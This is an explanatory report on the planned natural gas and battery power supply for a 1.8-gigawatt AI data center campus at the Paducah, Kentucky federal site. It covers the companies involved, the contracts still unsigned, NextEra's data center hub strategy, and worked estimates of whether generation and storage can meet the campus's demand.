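# The natural gas and battery power plan for the 1.8-gigawatt AI campus at Paducah, Kentucky

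## The Paducah project and the companies involved

The Paducah American Energy Hub is a planned AI data center campus in western Kentucky, with a natural gas power plant and batteries to supply it. The campus would stand on the grounds of the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a closed uranium enrichment plant in McCracken County that belongs to the US Department of Energy. The department announced the project on 29 July 2026 with the New York investment firm Brookfield, the Florida power company NextEra Energy and three local utilities. They expect $100 billion in private investment, about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

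At full size, the campus would draw up to 1.8 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, uses the utility industry's rule of thumb that one gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes. At that rate, 1.8 GW could power about 1.35 million homes. The system of Big Rivers Electric Corporation, the utility that would supply the campus at wholesale, now reaches a little over 120,000 homes, farms and businesses.

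In their joint press release, NextEra Energy's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* (2026), the partners say the power supply will be dedicated to the campus, arrive in stages as the campus grows, and add nothing to existing customers' bills. They tie the promise about bills to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House-backed commitment that data centers pay for the power and grid equipment they need. The Department of Energy says in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) that generation and storage together would exceed the campus's needs, and that the surplus would go to the regional grid. All these claims depend on contracts the partners had not yet signed at the time.

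### From enrichment plant to data center site

The Paducah plant enriched uranium from 1952 to 2013. According to Nuclear News' *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* (2025), it was the last government-owned enrichment plant operating in the United States. The Department of Energy still holds roughly 3,550 acres there and is cleaning up the site, which it expects to finish in 2065. Gaseous diffusion, the plant's enrichment process, used enormous amounts of electricity and a lot of water. Most of the site's appeal to a data center developer comes from the heavy transmission lines and the Ohio River water treatment plant that supplied them.

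In 2025 the Department of Energy published a list of 16 federal sites where it might invite technology companies to build. On 24 July it chose four to take forward: Paducah, Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

The request for offers for Paducah followed on 4 November 2025, with the government offering land on long-term lease. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), applicants would have to fund, build, run and eventually decommission whatever they put there. They would also have to secure their own interconnection, which means the studies, contract and equipment needed to connect a power plant or a large customer to the grid. The department said it would judge offers on technological readiness, financial viability and detailed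 plans for getting permits. Perkins Coie, a law firm that summarized the request for its clients, put the available land at about 785 acres and the site's potential at up to 3 GW of generation. Offers were due by 30 January 2026.

The department made its choice in July 2026. The Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that NextEra, its utility partners and Brookfield had teamed up to pursue the opportunity. The department, however, describes separate selections of Brookfield for the data center campus and NextEra for the energy infrastructure, and the joint release mentions a land lease only for Brookfield. None of the announcements names a competing bidder. Local people had been seeking a project like this for much longer. Greg Grissom, who runs the local electric cooperative, told the crowd at the announcement that it had been "in the making for over a decade", as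 Arnold (2026) reported for Kentucky's association of electric cooperatives.

Paducah is one of several such deals. In March 2026 the department announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, another old enrichment site. Earlier in July it picked the engineering contractor Amentum "to negotiate a lease" at Savannah River, according to the Associated Press. Selection at Paducah probably also gives a developer the right to negotiate, without guaranteeing a lease.

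### Who would do what

Brookfield, an investor in property and infrastructure, would lease the land, then build, finance and operate the data center. It does not plan to run its own AI models there. The partners expect the campus to run computing for "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies", so Brookfield's role would be close to that of a landlord, though it would also pay for a very large amount of electricity.

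NextEra would build and own the gas plant and the batteries. The Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet assigns this role to NextEra Energy Resources, which develops the group's power projects outside its Florida utility. The department also says NextEra plans to upgrade existing transmission equipment.

The campus would buy its power from Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative rather than directly from NextEra. An electric cooperative is a non-profit utility owned by the customers it serves. Jackson Purchase is based in Paducah and has more than 23,000 consumer-members in six counties. It is one of three local cooperatives in western Kentucky that own Big Rivers, a wholesale cooperative that runs power stations and high-voltage lines and sells them electricity in bulk. According to Big Rivers' *Media Kit 2026* (2026), Big Rivers generates the power and its member-owners "run the electricity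 to individual accounts," such as homes and businesses. Under the plan, Big Rivers would provide the campus's power at wholesale and Jackson Purchase would sell it to the campus at retail.

Big Rivers cannot supply the campus from its existing capacity. It owns 936 megawatts (MW) of generating capacity and can call on 1,114 MW in all, including power under contract from a federal agency. At full size, the campus would need 1,800 MW (1.8 gigawatts), about 1.6 times that total, and Big Rivers must also serve its present customers. The power must therefore come from NextEra's new plant, the regional market, or both. The partners have not published the terms on which NextEra's output would reach Big Rivers. Big Rivers might buy it under a long-term contract, or NextEra might sell into the market while Big Rivers buys from the market. The choice will strongly affect who bears the risk if something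 goes wrong.

The two cooperatives, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, already have an electric service agreement with a single large customer, Block Mining. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2026), the state's utility regulator, accepted it in February 2026. Big Rivers buys power for Block Mining in the regional market and passes the cost directly to it. The announcements do not show whether the Paducah agreement would work the same way.

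Paducah Power System is the city's own utility and has about 22,500 customers. It has a share of the output of the Prairie State power station and owns a small plant for hours of high demand. The announcements give it no role in supplying the campus. The companies list it as a "community supporter" and the department lists it as a "community partner", but neither explains what that involves.

Anyone looking for the contracts should know that the press releases get Big Rivers' name wrong. Their main text uses "Big Rivers Electric Power Corporation", including in *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus*, the copy of the joint release from the investor, Brookfield. The correct name is Big Rivers Electric Corporation, which appears in the company profile at the end of that release and which the regulator uses in its correspondence with the company.

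### The headline figures

The table combines the capacities in the joint release with the acreages and dates in the project's fact sheet.

| | Announced size | Site area | First operation, at the earliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center campus | Utility load up to 1.8 GW, of which more than 1.2 GW for computing | 600 acres | 2028 |
| Gas-fired power plant | Up to 2 GW | 200 acres | 2032 |
| Batteries | Up to 2.6 GW | 300 acres | 2028 |

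The utility load is all the power the campus would draw from its electricity supplier. More than 1.2 GW would go to computing equipment, and the rest, a little under a third of the load, would go to cooling, losses and other building needs.

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is delivered. One gigawatt sustained for an hour delivers one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy, so a campus drawing a steady 1.8 GW uses about 43 GWh a day.

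A gas plant can keep running as long as it has fuel, so its capacity in gigawatts describes most of what it can supply. A 2.6 GW battery, however, could run at full power for one hour or eight before it is empty, depending on how many gigawatt-hours it holds. The partners did not give a gigawatt-hour figure in the July announcements.

Batteries store electricity rather than generate it, and they give back slightly less than they take in. In their joint release, the companies add the capacity of the gas plant and the batteries to get "up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources", but only the gas plant, at up to 2 GW, would be a new source of energy.

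The figures for the plant and the batteries probably refer to nameplate capacity, the most that equipment can produce under rated conditions. Actual output is often lower because gas turbines lose some power in hot weather and any plant must sometimes stop for repairs. The words "up to" also allow the partners to build less than they announced.

The department describes the planned gas plant as "grid-connected", so the campus would not run on a private supply cut off from the grid. The grid's regional operator is the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), of which Big Rivers is a member. A regional grid operator generally owns no power plants. It directs which plants run from moment to moment across many utilities' territories, and it runs the market where those utilities buy and sell power.

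The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but the companies expect the campus to be fully built in 2032. According to the fact sheet, 2032 is also the earliest year the gas plant, the main power source, could start running. If that is right, the plant will start after the department's completion date. On any of these dates, the data center could open about four years before the gas plant.

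### What the partners have signed so far

In the joint release, the companies describe the whole project as "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation", meaning that the binding contracts did not yet exist. The partners used more tentative wording in the fact sheet and list of frequently asked questions they wrote for local residents. In those documents the cooperatives "would" provide service, rather than "will" as in the press releases, and the project is "still in its early stages".

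The land lease is the first unconfirmed part of the project. A week after the announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026) placed the development on "approximately 785 acres of leased land", but the department gave no signing date and has not announced a signing. It did publicize the signing when General Matter, a uranium enrichment company, leased a 100-acre parcel at Paducah.

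The locations of the power plant and batteries are also undecided. Greater Paducah Economic Development's *Paducah American Energy Hub Announcement* (2026) places the data center on the department's land, but the project partners expect the energy equipment to go "nearby", at sites they have not yet chosen. The three sites in the table total 1,100 acres and the leased land is 785 acres, so if both figures hold, at least 315 acres must be outside the leased land. The final footprint could be smaller, because the fact sheet counts whole sites and the equipment would cover only part of each.

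The Public Service Commission (PSC), which regulates both Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, must approve the power service agreement, the contract under which the two cooperatives would serve the campus. The commission has already ruled on another big data center in Big Rivers' territory, the developer TeraWulf's project at a former aluminum smelter in Hancock County. News From The States reported that the commission approved TeraWulf's contract after finding that it gave ratepayers "adequate protections", allocated the financial risks appropriately and set "fair, just and reasonable" rates. The Paducah partners can expect similar questions about their campus, whose load would be larger than everything Big Rivers can now supply.

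The Paducah agreement did not appear among the open tariff filings on Big Rivers' *Regulatory Affairs & Compliance* page in the summer of 2026. By early December, neither the department nor the companies appear to have announced a signed lease, a signed power agreement or a request for the commission's approval. None had appeared in news coverage either, though the commission's dockets could contain a filing that no reporter had covered.

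No one had named a tenant either. That may be the most important gap, because Brookfield would pay for its buildings and electricity with rent from AI companies using the computing space. Until one of them signs, 1.8 GW is only the size of the campus Brookfield hopes to fill.

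## NextEra's role and its other data center projects

NextEra Energy would build and own the gas plant and batteries at Paducah, so most of the plan's claims about electricity depend on what NextEra can and will do. It is the largest utility in the United States by some measures but not all, though news reports often simply call it the largest. At Paducah, it would not be acting as a utility in the usual sense.

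### The "largest US utility"

Calling NextEra the country's largest electric utility is safest when size is measured by market value, the combined price of all a company's shares. Covering Companies' *nextera profits surge ahead of nuclear restart power rate adjustment* (2025), from the journalism school of the City University of New York, ranks it first on that measure.

NextEra owns Florida Power & Light (FPL), which has more customers than any other single American electric utility. FPL supplies about 12 million people through roughly 6 million accounts. NextEra as a whole has fewer customers than Exelon, whose six utilities, including those serving Chicago and Philadelphia, have more than 10 million accounts. NextEra is also one of the country's biggest owners of power plants, though Constellation Energy may now produce more electricity a year because it bought the gas power producer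 Calpine in January 2026.

NextEra describes its size more carefully than the newspapers do. In the Paducah release, it calls the whole group the largest "electric power and energy infrastructure company in North America" and uses "America's largest electric utility" only for FPL.

The developer at Paducah is NextEra Energy Resources, one of the group's two main businesses. It competes with other developers to build power plants and sells their output wholesale. It has no captive customers, and no regulator sets rates to cover its costs. The other main business, FPL, has no announced role at Paducah. FPL has a monopoly on selling electricity to homes and businesses in its part of Florida, and the state regulator sets its rates to cover approved costs plus a return for shareholders.

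In Kentucky, NextEra would own power plants but serve no retail customers. If the gas plant ran over budget, NextEra could not ask the Public Service Commission for a rate increase, whereas FPL could ask its regulator in Florida for one. NextEra could collect only the payments set in its contracts or the market price for its power.

### How the developer would earn its money

A developer like Energy Resources normally signs a long-term contract, called a power purchase agreement, before it starts building. Banks lend against the contract because the buyer commits to paying for decades. For a gas plant, the contract often sets two charges. The buyer pays a capacity charge for each megawatt the plant keeps available, whether or not it runs, which repays the cost of construction. The buyer also pays an energy charge for each megawatt-hour delivered, which covers fuel and other running costs.

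The energy charge determines who bears the risk of fuel prices. The buyer bears it if the charge rises and falls with the price of gas, or if the contract is a tolling agreement, in which the buyer supplies the gas and pays the developer to turn it into electricity. If the contract fixes the energy charge in advance, the developer loses money when gas becomes expensive. Similarly, the developer pays for construction overruns if the capacity charge is fixed, while the buyer pays for them if the charge is based on the final cost.

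NextEra's deal with Google in Iowa shows how much such a contract can add to its earnings. In October 2025, Google agreed to buy power for 25 years from Duane Arnold, a 615-megawatt nuclear plant that closed in 2020 and that NextEra is restarting. According to S&P Global (2025), NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, expected the plant to add up to 16 cents a year to adjusted earnings per share, on average, over its first ten years after the restart. That is about 4% of what the group expects to earn per share in 2026. NextEra could make this forecast because it had a named buyer and a long contract. Even with the deal signed, its executives would not discuss the cost of the restart.

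At Paducah, NextEra has not named a buyer for the output of the gas plant or the batteries. The partners have also not disclosed the price, the length of any contract, who would pay for construction overruns or who would bear the risk of higher gas prices. They have not explained what NextEra would receive if the campus opened late or drew less power than planned. Ketchum has promised that the data center will "pay for its own power infrastructure", but without describing the contracts that would require it to.

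These terms matter because the sums are large. The similar plant that NextEra plans in Pennsylvania has a $17 billion budget, and announcements have put its size at 3.75 to 4.3 GW. At the same cost per gigawatt, 2 GW at Paducah would cost roughly $8 billion to $9 billion. This is a crude estimate, since the Pennsylvania budget may cover more than the plant. Recovering that much over 25 years would take more than $300 million a year before interest, profit or fuel.

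Lenders would want a buyer that could keep up such payments. Big Rivers owns less than half as much generating capacity as the new gas plant would have. If it agreed to buy all of the plant's output, it would probably need a guarantee from Brookfield or the AI companies renting the campus.

Whoever signs will be buying power in a seller's market. In October 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, Ketchum told analysts that he had never seen higher returns in the industry. He attributed this to demand outpacing supply, and said NextEra would seek higher prices as its existing contracts expired. These conditions give NextEra a good reason to want the Paducah project and suggest that the campus will pay a high price for its power.

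### From single power plants to hubs

Paducah is part of a wider NextEra strategy called "bring your own generation", in which the company offers to develop new generation alongside a data center at one large site, which it calls a hub. Data centers may otherwise wait years for the local utility to find spare power, and regulators increasingly worry that other customers will pay for the new plants.

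Ketchum has said that renewables and batteries usually come first, because they are quick to build, and gas plants come later. Paducah follows part of that pattern, with batteries from 2028 and gas from 2032, but the partners have announced no wind or solar power to charge the batteries in the meantime.

The hubs are much larger than the projects on which Energy Resources built its business. Energy Central's April 2026 summary, *NextEra contracted 4 GW of new generation projects in Q1*, reports that Ketchum dismissed projects of 200 to 300 megawatts as too small for the biggest data center companies. By then, NextEra was aiming for hubs of 2 to 5 GW. Paducah is near the bottom of that range counting only the gas plant, and near the top with the batteries included.

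By October 2026, NextEra was discussing 30 possible hubs and expected the number to reach 40 by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NextEra Energy Q3 2026* (2026). The company's goal is 15 GW of generation for large customers by 2035, with a possible upside of 30 GW. The hub count includes sites that may never get a customer, and NextEra has not published how many of its discussions end in a contract.

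NextEra's firmer commitments are with a few large technology companies. *NextEra expands data center plans* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that NextEra had about 6 GW operating or under contract with Google and Meta. Meta accounted for about 2.5 GW of that through 11 contracts, mostly for solar projects. NextEra and Google were also developing their first three joint data center campuses and looking for more sites.

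Another deal in the same article looks more like Paducah. NextEra signed a memorandum of understanding with Basin Electric, a wholesale power cooperative like Big Rivers but larger, to explore a gas plant in North Dakota that would anchor a data center campus of several gigawatts. Such a memorandum usually commits neither side to build, and Paducah was at a similar stage in July 2026.

The strategy has also moved NextEra, long known for wind and solar power, heavily toward gas. More than 18 GW of its 20-odd GW of data center power projects are gas-fired, according to *NextEra 3Q* (2026), from the gas industry newsletter Marcellus Drilling News. The company has been buying stakes in gas wells too. Its spokesman told reporters in December 2025 that the company still intended to build renewable, gas and nuclear power over the next decade.

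### The Texas and Pennsylvania hubs

NextEra's most advanced gas hubs, in Texas and Pennsylvania, have government money that Paducah lacks. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Approves NextEra Gas Expansion to Meet Rising Power Demand* (2026) reported that President Trump approved two NextEra projects under that promise in March 2026, with a combined capacity of up to 10 GW of gas-fired generation. Utility Dive put the cost at $16 billion for Texas and $17 billion for Pennsylvania.

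In its March statement, NextEra Energy (2026) made the investment in the two hubs subject to negotiating and signing definitive documents, the same condition that the partners attached to the Kentucky project in July. Less than five months later, on 12 August, NextEra Energy (2026) announced that it had signed agreements with the US Department of Commerce and the Japanese government. The agreements released a first $3.3 billion for developing the projects, including making down payments on turbines and choosing construction contractors.

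| | First two Texas and Pennsylvania hubs | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-fired capacity | Up to 10 GW in total | Up to 2 GW |
| Owner of the plants | Japan and the United States, jointly | NextEra |
| NextEra's role | Build and operate | Build and own |
| Money | First $3.3 billion released in August 2026 | Private; no financing terms published |
| Main agreements | Signed in August 2026 | Not announced as signed |
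| First equipment running | End of 2028 at the earliest | Batteries in 2028 at the earliest, gas plant in 2032 |
| Completion | 2032 | 2032, on the companies' schedule |

The Pennsylvania project now has a site in Fayette County, where officials had courted NextEra for six months, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Who Owns NextEra's Fayette, PA 3.75-GW Gas Plant?* (2026). The article calls it the East Riverside Energy Center. It would be the largest investment in the county's history, according to Zito's *'Trump power plant' coming to Fayette County, Pennsylvania* (2026). Its size was still changing, from the 4.3 GW Senator Dave McCormick gave in August to the newsletter's 3.75 GW in September.

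NextEra then added a third federal hub, and it had definitive agreements for all three by its third-quarter earnings call on 21 October (Penrod, 2026, *NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects*). *NextEra Energy Secures $5.7B for Federal Gas Hubs Serving AI Demand* (Jennifer L, 2026) gives their combined size as 16.5 GW and their locations as Texas and Pennsylvania. Subtracting the first two hubs' figures leaves about 6.5 GW and $2.4 billion of initial funding for the third. If NextEra counts these hubs toward its goal of 15 GW by 2035, it could pass the goal without building anything at Paducah.

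Paducah, which the Department of Energy also calls an energy hub, was not one of the three signed hubs. It is probably among the 30 under discussion. 24/7 Wall St.'s account of the quarter covers both groups and the company's merger plans but does not mention Paducah. Time on an investor call is limited, so little discussion of the project there would not mean it was in trouble. Still, a signed power contract for a 2 GW plant would have been news for shareholders, and none of the coverage reports one.

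The federal hubs are therefore ahead of Paducah on money and equipment, but they may not be ahead on customers. In its August announcement, NextEra named no data center company that will use the power from either of the first two hubs, whereas Paducah at least has Brookfield to build and run the campus. The federal hubs also still need permits.

The difference in ownership makes Paducah a harder decision for NextEra. Japan and the United States would own the first two federal hubs, so NextEra can order turbines for them without using its own money. At Paducah, it would have to use its own money or borrow, and it would be left with the plant if the campus failed. A cautious company would wait for a firm buyer before making large payments.

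### NextEra's capacity to deliver

NextEra has built gas plants of roughly the size proposed for Paducah. Its Florida utility, FPL, replaced old oil-burning units with combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat of their gas turbines to drive a steam turbine. FPL opened a plant of about 1.7 GW at Okeechobee in 2019 and one of about 1.2 GW at Dania Beach in 2022. A gas plant of up to 2 GW at Paducah would therefore be a large but familiar kind of project for the group. The Florida plants are good evidence that NextEra can handle the engineering. They are weaker evidence that it would build without a regulator's approval and millions of customers to pay for the plant, because FPL had both.

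The batteries would be a bigger increase in scale at a single site. FPL finished a 409-megawatt battery in Manatee County, Florida, in 2021, when it was among the largest in the world. The Paducah batteries would total up to 2.6 GW, more than six times as much. But batteries are made up of repeated units, so a company can scale them up more easily than a gas plant. Energy Resources also buys them in quantity, and signed contracts for 1.9 GW of battery storage in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

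Energy Resources' backlog is a bigger concern for the Paducah project. The renewable and storage projects it has agreed to build but not yet finished grew from 29.6 GW in October 2025 to about 36.7 GW a year later. In the third quarter of 2025, it put 1.7 GW into service and removed 0.9 GW from the backlog because of permitting and other delays. Ketchum expected all or most of the delayed projects to return. The gas hubs are in addition to this backlog, and the first two federal hubs are due to be completed in 2032, the same year as Paducah.

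All these projects will need many of the same workers. According to Energy Central, NextEra had enough turbines for its gas program in April 2026 but too few skilled workers, and contractors were losing people to competing projects such as terminals for exporting liquefied gas. Specialist crews travel, so Paducah may have to compete for them even with distant terminals on the Gulf Coast. NextEra has signed commitments to two governments in Texas and Pennsylvania but has so far announced no contract to deliver power at Paducah, so a shortage of crews could affect Paducah first.

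NextEra is also trying to complete a $67 billion takeover of Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. Shareholders of both companies approved the deal in September 2026, and NextEra expects to close it in the second half of 2027. The deal first needs approval from federal agencies and from regulators in Virginia, North Carolina and South Carolina.

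The merger faces resistance in Virginia. Two days before the October earnings call, the staff of the state's utility regulator recommended rejecting it as proposed, Marcellus Drilling News reported, and Governor Abigail Spanberger demanded a six-year freeze on rates. Ketchum answered that he looked forward to "prosecuting this case". The recommendation does not bind the regulators, and the phrase "as proposed" leaves room for a deal on better terms for customers.

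Neither outcome would directly decide anything in Kentucky. If the merger succeeds, NextEra will have to absorb a very large utility between 2027 and 2032, when it would also be building at Paducah. A long rate freeze would also limit the new business's earnings, which could perhaps reduce what the group can spend elsewhere. If the merger fails, NextEra will have more money and attention for its hubs, but Paducah will still have to compete for both with about 30 other sites.

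NextEra could probably build the Paducah plant if it had a paying customer and enough workers. It is harder to judge whether NextEra will commit the money, because the terms that would make the project profitable are still unpublished. A signed contract for the plant's output, or a turbine order or construction contract specifically for Paducah, would be better evidence that it will than another hub announcement.

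## How the gas plant and batteries compare with the campus's demand

If NextEra builds everything it has announced, the partners expect the project to make more electricity than the campus uses. The Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet claims only that the gas plant's capacity will exceed the data center's projected demand. The hub's answers to residents' questions describe the project as "structured to generate more power than needed", with the surplus going to the grid. The Department of Energy includes the batteries, but it compares a rate of delivery, "generation and storage capacity", with an amount delivered, the campus's "energy needs".

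The fact sheet's claim is true on the announced figures, because the plant's nameplate capacity of 2 GW exceeds the campus's 1.8 GW demand by 0.2 GW. That surplus is a tenth of the plant's capacity, so a 10% loss of output on a hot afternoon would erase it. The partners have not published the details needed to tell whether the surplus would last through a whole year, a breakdown or a cold week, but calculations with stated assumptions can narrow the answer considerably.

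### From 1.8 GW of load to 1.2 GW of computing

Only about two-thirds of the campus's maximum load would reach the computers. Transformers and backup power supplies each lose a little electricity. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it use more electricity. A developer also asks its supplier for enough power for the hottest day of the year, when cooling uses the most electricity.

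Power usage effectiveness is a data center's total power use divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At Paducah, the total is 1.8 GW and the computing equipment's share is 1.2 GW, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data center operators, found an industry average of 1.54 in 2025, but that average includes many old buildings. Google reports about 1.09 for its data centers.

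A ratio of 1.5 is therefore high for a new campus, probably because 1.8 GW is a ceiling while the published ratios are yearly averages. The partners also say "over" 1.2 GW, so the true ratio may be lower. The closed-loop cooling they plan could raise the ratio, since cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity in hot weather.

If the computers ran at full power all year and the ratio averaged 1.2, the campus would draw 1.44 GW on average, or 80% of its maximum, and less if the computers were sometimes idle. The calculations below use both a constant 1.8 GW, the most demanding case, and the 80% average.

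The Paducah American Energy Hub project page labels the 1.8 GW "Utility Load", which means electricity the project draws from the grid. Srivastava and Kearney, reporting for Reuters, instead described it as electricity "that could be supplied to the grid".

### Why the 4.6 GW total misleads

The trade press has repeated the partners' 4.6 GW total for the gas plant and batteries. The figure appears in the headline of Patel's (2026) POWER magazine story, *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*.

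With full batteries and every turbine running, the gas plant and batteries could together deliver 4.6 GW for a few hours. Once the batteries were empty, the gas plant could still deliver 2 GW, but the batteries would need recharging. If they recharged at full power while the campus was running at its maximum, the batteries and campus would draw 4.4 GW, more than twice what the gas plant can make.

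The batteries reduce the energy available over a year because a typical lithium-ion installation returns only about 85% of the electricity it takes in. If the Paducah batteries could run for four hours at full power, one full cycle a day would lose about 1.8 GWh daily, or 0.67 terawatt-hours (TWh; 1 TWh is 1,000 GWh) a year. That is more than a third of the 1.75 TWh that the gas plant's 0.2 GW surplus would provide if kept up all year.

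When grid operators check whether a region has enough capacity, they discount each gas plant and battery according to how much it can deliver when supply is short, then add them together.

### The gas plant over a full year

A campus drawing 1.8 GW all year would use 15.8 TWh. A 2 GW plant running at full power all year would generate 17.5 TWh. To match the campus, the plant would have to produce 90% of that maximum, which is called a capacity factor of 90%. If the campus averaged 80% of its maximum load, it would use 12.6 TWh and the plant would need a capacity factor of 72%.

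American combined-cycle plants have recently averaged between 55% and 60% of their maximum possible output, according to the US Energy Information Administration. This is well below the 90% figure for Paducah, but the comparison is a little unfair because most of those plants slow down or stop when other power is cheaper, such as on mild or windy nights. They could have run longer if there had been demand for their electricity.

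Availability is a better guide to what the plant could produce. It is the share of a plant's maximum output that it could have produced after allowing for maintenance and breakdowns. Combined-cycle plants usually reach about 85%, and good ones exceed that.

| Campus's average draw | Energy used in a year | Capacity factor needed from 2 GW | If the plant averages 60% | If the plant averages 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
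| 1.8 GW (constant full load) | 15.8 TWh | 90% | 5.3 TWh short | 0.9 TWh short |
| 1.44 GW (80% of maximum) | 12.6 TWh | 72% | 2.1 TWh short | 2.3 TWh over |

At 85% of its capacity, the plant would generate as much electricity over a year as the campus would use if it averaged about 94% of its maximum load. Most data centers probably run below that, so a yearly surplus is plausible. But the plant would have to run nearly every hour it could, and NextEra would not decide that alone. MISO normally calls on the cheapest available plants first. When power from elsewhere cost less than burning gas at Paducah, it would make sense to turn the plant down and let the campus use the cheaper power. If that happened often enough in a year, the plant could generate less electricity than the campus used, even if nothing went wrong.

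### When part of the plant stops

Yearly totals don't show the hours when the plant is partly shut. The partners have not disclosed the number or size of the generating units, or what type of plant it would be. Their answers to residents mention water to cool the units, which suggests a combined-cycle plant, because its steam turbine needs cooling and a simple gas turbine needs little. A combined-cycle plant is also more efficient, which would suit a campus that runs day and night.

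If the plant had two 1 GW units and one stopped while the campus was at full load, the campus would be 0.8 GW short. At 80% of full load, the shortfall would be 0.44 GW.

Smaller units would reduce the shortfall if one failed. Megaproject (2025) reported that two Kentucky utilities were building a 645 MW gas unit at Mill Creek, near Louisville, to replace old coal units. Three units of about that size would supply nearly 2 GW, and losing one would leave the Paducah campus about 0.5 GW short at full load. The shortfall would also depend on how NextEra connects the turbines. In a common design, two gas turbines feed one steam turbine, so if one gas turbine fails, the unit loses about half its output.

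Such shortfalls would be routine. If the plant had two 1 GW units, each available 85% of the time, and maintenance were timed so that they were never out together, one unit would be out for 30% of the year, or about 110 days. With the campus at constant full load, the project would send about 1.2 TWh a year to the grid while both units ran and need about 2.1 TWh a year from elsewhere while one was out. Real outages are more varied, since plants also run at reduced power, but the project would clearly both supply power to the grid and draw power from it.

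Big Rivers could not easily fill a gap of 0.8 GW, which is nearly three-quarters of the capacity it has for its existing members. Its long-range plan, filed with the state in September 2026, keeps its own coal and gas plants running past 2050 (Niemeyer, 2026, *Western Kentucky utility projects keeping its existing fossil fuel-fired power plants*). The plan also lists Paducah as one of five data center inquiries, out of 31, that had advanced beyond the initial stages.

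If a unit failed, the batteries or the regional market would have to supply the missing power, or Brookfield's tenants would have to use less.

### How long the batteries would last

The partners have not disclosed how long the batteries can run at full power. Four hours is common for large American batteries, and two hours is also widespread. The battery developer Plus Power operates nine American sites that average about 2.5 hours, based on the totals of 1,650 MW and 4,150 MWh in its joint announcement with TVA of a new project.

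| Assumed duration | Energy stored | Time carrying the full 1.8 GW | Time covering a 0.8 GW shortfall | Time to recharge from a 0.2 GW surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 5.2 GWh | 2.9 hours | 6.5 hours | 31 hours |
| Four hours | 10.4 GWh | 5.8 hours | 13 hours | 61 hours |

The recharging times are based on 85% efficiency. To deliver 10.4 GWh, the four-hour batteries must take in about 12.2 GWh, which takes two and a half days at 0.2 GW. If the campus drew 80% of its maximum load, the gas plant would have 0.56 GW to spare and could recharge the batteries in about 22 hours. NextEra could also charge them from the grid overnight, and probably would.

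All these times are for fully charged batteries. NextEra will want to earn money by charging them when power is cheap and selling when it is expensive, so they may well be half empty when a turbine trips. The four-hour batteries would then cover a 0.8 GW shortfall for 6.5 hours instead of 13.

Even the longer time is enough to cover only a short breakdown. It gives operators time to start other plants, buy power or shut down computing jobs in an orderly way, but it is far too short to cover a major overhaul. If one 1 GW unit were out for three weeks with the campus at full load, the shortfall would be about 400 GWh, nearly 40 times what the four-hour batteries hold.

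The batteries would still be very large by local standards. Niemeyer reported that Big Rivers modeled adding 200 MW of batteries to its own system in a scenario with strict limits on carbon emissions. NextEra proposes 13 times that capacity for one customer.

### What batteries can do for an AI campus

The partners have described only one use for the batteries. According to the Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet, the data center will use them "to avoid straining the electric grid during times of peak local consumption". The batteries could have other uses too, because the power demand of AI computing can change faster than a power plant can adjust its output.

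Training a large AI model can involve tens of thousands of processors that calculate at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next round. They use much less power during the exchange, so their total demand rises and falls, often every few seconds or faster. Choukse and colleagues (2025), who include engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, documented these swings with data from working systems in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. They warned that swings at certain frequencies could physically damage grid equipment. For example, a load that pulses at a natural vibration frequency of a large turbine's shaft can wear out the metal. This risk would matter at Paducah because the turbines would be close to the computers.

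Larger changes can follow when a job stops. *Characteristics and Risks of Emerging Large Loads* (2025), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, describes a data center whose load fell from about 450 MW to 40 MW in 36 seconds, or nearly 700 MW a minute. A large combined-cycle unit can typically change its output by tens of megawatts a minute. If no battery is available to absorb the difference, the rest of the grid has to.

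A battery can switch between charging and discharging in a fraction of a second. Smoothing fast swings in demand takes a lot of power but very little energy. If the Paducah computers' demand dropped by 0.36 GW (30% of 1.2 GW) for five seconds, the batteries would need to absorb only half a megawatt-hour. A 2.6 GW installation with four hours of storage would hold about 20,000 times as much. NextEra would not need that much battery capacity to smooth these swings, and some of the smoothing could happen inside the buildings. Nvidia has added small amounts of energy storage to the power supplies of its GB300 systems, and said in 2025 that its smoothing features could cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.

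Batteries can also help when there is a fault on the grid, such as a short circuit on a power line. Even if the voltage dips for only a fraction of a second, a data center's protective equipment may switch the building from the grid to backup power. In northern Virginia in July 2024, a faulty power line caused a series of dips, and about 1,500 MW of data center load dropped off the grid almost at once, according to a 2025 NERC incident review. Grid operators then had to reduce generation because there was too much power on the system.

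A similar event at Paducah could remove up to 1.8 GW of demand in seconds while the gas plant was still running. Batteries with room to charge could absorb the plant's output until its operators reduced it. They might also prevent the disconnection by keeping the campus's voltage from dropping. That would depend on where the batteries were installed and how NextEra programmed their power electronics, and NextEra has announced neither.

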